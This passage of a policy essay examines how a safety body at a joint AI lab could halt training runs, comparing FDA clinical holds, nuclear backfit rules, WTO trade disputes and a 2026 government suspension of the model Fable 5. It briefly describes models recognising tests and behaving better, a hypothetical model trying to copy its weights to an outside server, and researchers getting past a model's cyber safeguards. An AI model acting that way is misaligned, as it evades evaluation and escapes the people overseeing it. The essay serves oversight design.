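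Under the July 2026 version, meeting the research threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security projects, comprehensive logging of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, better testing of its safeguards and externally reviewed risk reports. It must delay development in only two situations. If it has a clear lead, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has the lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model has contained the risk, Anthropic must wait until its own protections are as good. Neither duty applies when the evidence about competitors is unclear, as it often will be.

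Anthropic has delayed a training run even though its published criteria did not clearly require it to stop. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues for a slower pace but still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

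Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait does not depend on a test result, and its length is known in advance. But Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise inadequate and imagines six more generations of models after AI begins to improve itself. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, compared with about 12 to 18 months at the length Amodei recommended.

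### Where fixed criteria fail

Criteria fixed in advance can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in October 2024 partly because the tests might miss new risks, and partly because they might be stricter than the real danger required. A joint lab could let its safety body hold a run briefly for an unlisted reason, and extend the hold only if further evidence supported it. Monitoring committees have some of this freedom too. The candidiasis trial's committee considers new evidence from other studies as well as the trial's own results.

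Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, as Anthropic's policy acknowledges. In the earlier example of 100 runs, the test caught 90% of dangerous runs, and a run that passed had a 0.23% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models it would have caught recognised the test and behaved well, it would catch only 45%, and a run that passed would have a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. If a needless halt costs $1 billion and a missed danger costs $100 billion, the body should halt any run with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. That would now include runs that pass, but a criterion written for the original test would let them continue.

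Finally, an overcautious body could write its caution into the criteria and apply it to every run. Anthropic originally required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that could copy themselves and adapt without help. It later decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3, and made it a reason for further evaluation instead. A joint lab would need to correct such mistakes, but not during an argument about a particular run, so it could keep the criteria fixed during each run and revise them between runs.

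The body also shouldn't write the criteria alone. The lab's managers could propose changes, and outside experts could judge them using saved checkpoints from earlier runs. If the draft criteria would have halted 15 of the last 40 harmless runs, the member states could decide, before adopting the criteria, whether the extra protection was worth that many needless halts.

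## The duty to justify a halt

When a training run meets a stopping criterion that everyone agreed on in advance, the reason for halting it is already written down. If a safety body halts a run for any other reason, a duty to justify would require its officials to state in writing, by a deadline, what they found and what would lead them to lift the halt. Without that duty, they could simply announce the decision.

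A duty to justify a halt might reduce overcaution. An official who has to write down the downsides of a halt can't easily overlook them, and the lab's managers get something specific to dispute. The duty might also discourage officials from ordering warranted halts. Drug regulators, nuclear regulators and governments that restrict food imports already have duties of this kind. The US government had no such duty when it stopped the use of an AI model in June 2026.

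### Clinical holds

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it sends the FDA its trial plan, animal results and manufacturing details. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA orders a clinical hold, which can also suspend a trial already under way. A hold stops research rather than sales, so it is closer to a veto over AI training than the FDA's power to refuse a finished drug is.

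The FDA can put a trial of an investigational new drug (IND) on hold only for reasons listed in its *IND Application Procedures*. For a first trial in people, these include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, misleading documents, and too little information to assess the risk. For later trials, the agency can also order a hold if the plan clearly can't meet its objectives.

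The procedure has six steps:

1. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, FDA staff first try to settle the problem with the company.
2. The director of the review division, or someone acting for the director, orders the hold. A telephone call is enough, but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) the director must identify the studies and briefly explain why.
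3. The director sends a written explanation as soon as possible, and within 30 days at most.
4. The company responds in writing to every problem in the letter.
5. Within 30 days of a complete response, the FDA lifts the hold or keeps it, and gives its reasons in writing. Congress put this duty to reply into law in 1997.
6. A company that still disagrees can ask for the decision to be reconsidered.

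If the FDA misses the deadline in step 5, the trial stays stopped, whereas a trial that has not been put on hold can start if the agency doesn't respond.

The FDA can order a halt without showing that a drug is dangerous, because missing information is sufficient grounds. The company must then supply the information, which it is usually best placed to do. The agency must explain its decision, but it doesn't have to estimate how much the delay will harm patients or weigh that harm against the drug's risks.

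FDA officials order holds fairly often even though they have to explain them. In the 2013 financial year, the agency's main drug centre received 1,410 initial applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within 30 days. At that rate, a joint lab that started 12 runs a year would have about one hold a year. The share can be higher when regulators know less about a product. About a quarter of the applications to test plant-based drugs that the FDA received up to 2020 were initially put on hold or withdrawn, according to *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management*.

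More than half of the trials the FDA put on hold in 2013 were active within a year. The companies may have fixed real problems in the meantime, so this doesn't show that the holds were needless. The most common problems were in manufacturing, such as impurities, and companies could have avoided many of them by following the FDA's published guidelines. Publishing the grounds for a halt can therefore prevent some halts, because people know what to fix before they apply.

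Outsiders have little chance to judge the FDA's reasons for a clinical hold, because the agency sends those reasons to the company. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* notes that information about holds comes from company disclosures. A company can keep quiet about an embarrassing hold or describe it flatteringly. In a joint lab, the safety body should at least send its reasons for a halt to all the member states as well as to the managers.

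### The US nuclear backfit rule

The owner of a nuclear plant worries that the NRC will approve the plant and later demand changes to it. The agency calls such a demand a backfit. In 1986 GAO reported that the NRC had needed to define the word more precisely to end disagreements about which demands counted. GAO also thought that only designated officials should impose backfits, and only after a documented analysis.

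The current rule, *Backfitting* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires NRC staff to write an analysis before they impose a backfit. They consider what the change is for, what work it requires, how it affects the risk to the public and to workers, and what it costs, including downtime or construction delay. The agency's executive director for operations, or a delegate, must approve the analysis. The NRC can require the change only if it would bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection and the gain justifies the costs to that plant.

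This is a heavier duty than the FDA's, because the NRC has to compare the benefit of its demand with the cost. But the comparison covers costs for the plant. It would probably be hard to include deaths from coal smoke if the plant closed or opened late.

The NRC can skip the comparison in three situations: when a plant breaks its licence or existing rules, when the public would otherwise lack adequate protection, and when the agency is defining what "adequate" means. Staff must still write down their reasons and say which exception they are using. If they have to act immediately, they can write the reasons afterwards.

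The exceptions let the NRC deal with a dangerous plant without arguing about money, but an official could try to avoid the analysis by presenting an ordinary improvement as a matter of adequate protection. Officials may also fail to use an exception when it applies. According to the NRC's inspector general, the staff who let Davis-Besse keep running were thinking largely about the owner's costs.

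There is little evidence on how well the rule works. The rule covers demands made since October 1985, by which time American utilities had stopped ordering reactors, so later construction costs can't tell us much about its effect. The government evidently doesn't think the rule has solved the problem, because in July 2026 the NRC proposed a stricter test for changes it requires during construction. It would no longer accept "increased standardization" of reactors as a reason to alter an approved design. A limit on the NRC's own demands also can't prevent the kind of delay Patel describes at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where the owner needed permission for its own design changes, some of which "may not have been important to safety". An AI lab that had to ask permission for every small adjustment to a training run could lose time in the same way, even if the safety body never halted anything.

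A joint lab could use a similar comparison to stop safety tests from piling up. In the earlier example, each test wrongly flagged 2% of harmless runs. With 29 tests in place, a thirtieth would halt another 1.1% of harmless runs. If the lab starts 12 runs a year and a needless halt costs $1 billion, the extra test would cost about $134 million a year. If a missed danger costs $100 billion, the test is worth adding only if it lowers the yearly chance of missing one by more than about 0.13 percentage points. The person who proposed the test would have to make that case in writing.

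### Provisional measures under Article 5.7

Under the World Trade Organization's food-safety agreement, a government that restricts imports to protect health must normally base the restriction on a scientific risk assessment. Article 5.7 lets it act provisionally when there is too little evidence for an assessment. The article concerns disputes between governments, which makes it relevant to a lab that several states share.

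*Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement* (Andrew Lang, 2008) sets out the four conditions that the WTO's judges apply. The scientific evidence must be insufficient, and the government must base its measure on the information available. It must then seek the further information needed for a more objective assessment, and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". A measure that fails any of these conditions loses the protection of Article 5.7.

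The agreement sets no length for a reasonable period, and nobody enforces the article unless another government complains. Japan relied on the article to defend a rule against the codling moth, a fruit pest. Exporters had to show that their quarantine treatment worked on one variety of apple, and then repeat the tests for every other variety. The United States complained that there was no evidence that the variety mattered, and that a 48-year-old measure could hardly be provisional. Japan lost because it had neither looked for the missing evidence nor reviewed the rule in a reasonable time.

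Lang thinks the judges attach the wrong penalty to this failure. If a government has good grounds for a provisional measure but neglects the research, he would order it to do the research and leave the measure in place.

A joint lab would face the same choice if its safety body halted a run and then failed to test the model. Lifting the halt would expose the public to a danger nobody had ruled out. But if the halt stayed in force however long the body neglected the tests, it could last as long as Japan's rule. In the earlier example of a model that sometimes tried to copy its weights, letting the run continue had an expected loss of $680 million, while another week of waiting cost $34 million. With those figures, it would be better to keep the run halted for a short time and give the tests to somebody else.

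### Europe's stalled approval of modified crops

Between June 1999 and August 2003, the European Communities (now part of the EU) had a moratorium on approving genetically modified products, though they never formally adopted it and denied it existed. *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a summary of the case, attributes the moratorium to actions and omissions by five member states, the European Commission or both. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO, and a panel ruled against Europe in September 2006.

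The panel treated the moratorium as a procedural delay and judged the stalled approvals under a clause requiring governments to complete approvals "without undue delay", rather than under Article 5.7. The WTO (2006) reports that Europe had broken this clause for 24 of the 27 products in the dispute. Article 5.7 came up only over bans that individual countries had placed on products Europe had already approved. Those countries couldn't claim that the evidence was insufficient for a risk assessment, because there was enough to carry one out.

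*Prior Approval Systems and the Substance* criticises the panel for treating what amounted to a ban on sales as a procedural delay. As a result, Europe did not have to support the moratorium itself with a risk assessment. A safety body could similarly avoid a duty to justify a halt by repeatedly extending its review of a training run without ever refusing it. The founders of a joint lab could prevent this by requiring the body to justify a long delay in writing, just as it would a refusal.

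Oliva and Zarrilli (2007) explain in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* that whether a delay was "undue" depended mainly on the reason for it. A government may take the time it reasonably needs to check that a product meets its requirements. The application for a modified potato had been pending for more than seven years, and the panel still did not find that the complainants had proved undue delay. The panel allowed for precaution within reasonable limits, but it rejected two general reasons for the moratorium, that Europe was preparing better legislation and that the science was still developing. It thought Europe could have attached conditions to its approvals instead.

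Under this standard, a safety body could halt a run to complete a particular test, but not just to wait for AI safety research to mature. MAGIC's rule that a lab must wait until it can prove a system safe would be hard to defend. The stakes might justify allowing longer halts for AI, though. An earlier appeal ruling, quoted in the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), accepts that responsible governments commonly act prudently where people could suffer irreversible harm.

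Howse and Horn argue in *European Communities* that the panel should have paid more attention to weaknesses in Europe's original risk assessments. They also point out that the companies seeking approval held much of the information about the risks. The managers of a joint lab would have the same advantage, so a duty to justify halts must come with a duty for the lab to hand over its test results.

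The ruling's practical effect is uncertain. The WTO (2010) reported that the EU had authorised 34 modified products between the panel's creation and December 2010, but that the United States complained the EU had approved none since August. Europe had also changed its legislation, so the approvals may not have resulted from the ruling. Weimer and Pisani describe one type of maize that received six scientific opinions before an EU court condemned the Commission's handling of the application.

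The case took 40 months from the first complaint to the ruling. An AI model that stays current for 10 to 15 months would be obsolete long before such a process ended.

### The Fable 5 order

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released the AI model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States, among them Anthropic employees. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

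Although the order concerned access to a released model rather than training, it shows what can happen when officials stop something important without having to explain why.

The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards were supposed to block, which attackers might also have been able to do. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood the method to be asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models could also find.

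Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but some outsiders agreed. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks that other public models didn't share. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

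A senior White House official, speaking anonymously to Politico, defended the order as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic had alarmed Washington in April by describing how well Mythos could hack. The two sides were already in a dispute, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and the company had sued. The government published no finding that would help anyone judge whether that dispute influenced the order or officials simply feared an attack.

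The legal tool didn't require a justification. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used a confidential letter of the kind used to notify a single company that it now needs an export licence. Officials cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreign nationals from every country. They didn't say which military uses they had in mind. It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June argues that it doesn't. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it.

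On 26 June OpenAI announced that only government-approved customers, initially about 20, could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The administration had requested the limit. OpenAI said that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold and that such control should not become permanent. On the same day, the government let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed off. Favoring vetted users may have been reasonable, since a few of them are less likely to misuse a model than the public is. But companies had no way to work out what would satisfy the government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that even the administration didn't seem to know what it would require before a broad release.

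Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic and the government had negotiated these terms in private, so the next company could learn little from them.

Under the FDA's 30-day deadline, counted from 12 June, the full written reasons would have been due on 12 July, 11 days after the order ended and too late to help. A joint lab would need a much shorter deadline.

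Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5 and could see that it was gone. A halted training run has no users, so fewer people outside the lab would ask why it was stopped, and a formal duty to explain the halt would matter more.

### Proposed reforms and where they stand

The Atlantic Council essay proposes that the Commerce Department publish its criteria for restricting a released model, including how serious a danger must be, how much notice the company gets and how it can appeal. Congress would then put the criteria into law. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests frontier models, would assess the danger, and the department could act only on the centre's written finding. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

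Most of this would suit a joint lab, but the essay would also require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm". That is too demanding for a training run, where a halt is usually meant to come before any harm occurs. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch could not have met that standard.

Anthropic said in its reply that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Ten days before the government stopped Fable 5, President Trump had told agencies to design a voluntary system by 1 August under which companies could share their most advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release. Classified tests would determine which models the system covered. The system would not by itself stop the Commerce Department from issuing another order under export law.

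Congress has not filled the gap, because none of the frontier AI bills described earlier has become law. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would even add a power to issue emergency halting orders.

### What a halt notice could contain

A joint lab's safety body could give its reasons on a single page. This sample uses the earlier example of a model that tried to copy its weights to an outside server in 3 of 200 simulated tests:

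| Item | Sample entry |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Hold this run at its latest checkpoint for up to 30 days. Other runs may continue. |
| Evidence | Three attempts in 200 tests, with the full logs attached. The model may have misread an instruction. |
| Probability of serious harm if the run continues | 0.068% overall: 0.3% if the tendency is real and 0.01% if it is not. The staff think there is a 20% chance that it is real. |
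| Expected cost of delay | $34 million a week in idle chips, plus the managers' estimate of the benefits that users will receive late. |
| Alternatives | Letting the run continue has an expected loss of $680 million and cancelling it $1 billion, compared with $424 million for the hold. |
| What would lift the halt | No more than 9 attempts in 1,000 further tests. |
| Next steps | The names of the people running the tests, and the date by which they will report. |
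| Signatures | The officials who ordered the hold, and any who disagreed. |

The safety body should estimate the risk, and the lab's managers should estimate the benefits lost to delay, because each side knows its own subject best. Both have a reason to exaggerate, so each should be able to attach a correction to the other's figures. Putting the two estimates on one page makes the lost benefits harder to ignore. Recording the estimated probability of harm also lets a reviewer score the safety body's forecasts later.

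The safety body should check the condition for lifting the halt before anyone signs the notice, because a condition that sounds reasonable can be nearly impossible to meet. The harmless model in the earlier example makes an attempt in 0.5% of tests, so it would fail 78% of the time if the notice required no attempts in 300 tests. The same model would meet the condition in the sample notice about 97% of the time, while a dangerous model that made attempts in 3% of tests would almost never meet it.

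The full notice should go to the managers and all the member states within 48 hours. The public could get a summary that leaves out how the model tried to escape, because those details might help an attacker. To extend the hold beyond 30 days, the body would have to issue a new notice with new evidence or explain why the tests were taking longer. If the body misses a deadline, the case should go straight to the reviewer, but the run should not restart automatically.

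### Whether a duty to give reasons deters justified halts

Officials who must justify a halt may let a dangerous run continue to avoid the extra work and a written record that could embarrass them. This duty raises c, the unpleasantness of ordering a halt, in the earlier formula for an official's threshold, c/(s × d × a).

How much harm this does depends on how much trouble halts already caused the official. If one official bears all the blame for an accident at once, the earlier figures give the correct threshold, 0.1%, when c is 1. If writing the notice adds 0.5 to c, the threshold rises to 0.15%, and the official becomes too lax. But if halts used to cause the official almost no trouble, with c at 0.1, the threshold was 0.01%, and the notice raises it to 0.06%, which is closer to the correct level. So a duty to justify helps most when the people a safety body stops put little pressure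 on it, and it could make matters worse if managers and governments already make halts unpleasant.

One remedy is to require officials to fill in the same page when the body lets a run continue after an alarming test result, explaining why they didn't halt it. Neither choice would then let them avoid the paperwork.

A duty to give written reasons also doesn't have to delay an emergency stop, because officials can be allowed to act before they write them. The FDA can order a hold by telephone, and the NRC can require an urgent change before it documents its reasons. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan similarly lets staff stop a training run first and justify the decision afterwards.

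This answers only part of the objection, because an official who expects to fail the later test may not stop the run at all. The standard of evidence should therefore be low at first and rise with the length of the halt. These figures show how much a halt would have to lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster to be worthwhile, counting only idle chips for the two holds:

| Decision | Cost | Reduction in risk needed |
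| --- | --- | --- |
| One-day hold | $4.8 million | 1 in 208,000 |
| One-month hold | $144 million | 1 in 6,900 |
| Cancelling a harmless run | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

An engineer who stops a run for a day because of one strange log entry should only have to describe the entry and what to check next. The body would need test results to justify a month-long halt, and a fairly strong case to cancel the run.

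Reasons given later can also be less honest. After an emergency stop, officials will be tempted to look for evidence that they were right and replace a weak original reason with a better one. The engineer's first note should stay in the record unchanged, and later findings should be listed separately. An official whose first reason turned out to be wrong should face no penalty if it was sensible at the time. Otherwise, the next engineer who sees something strange may decide to wait.
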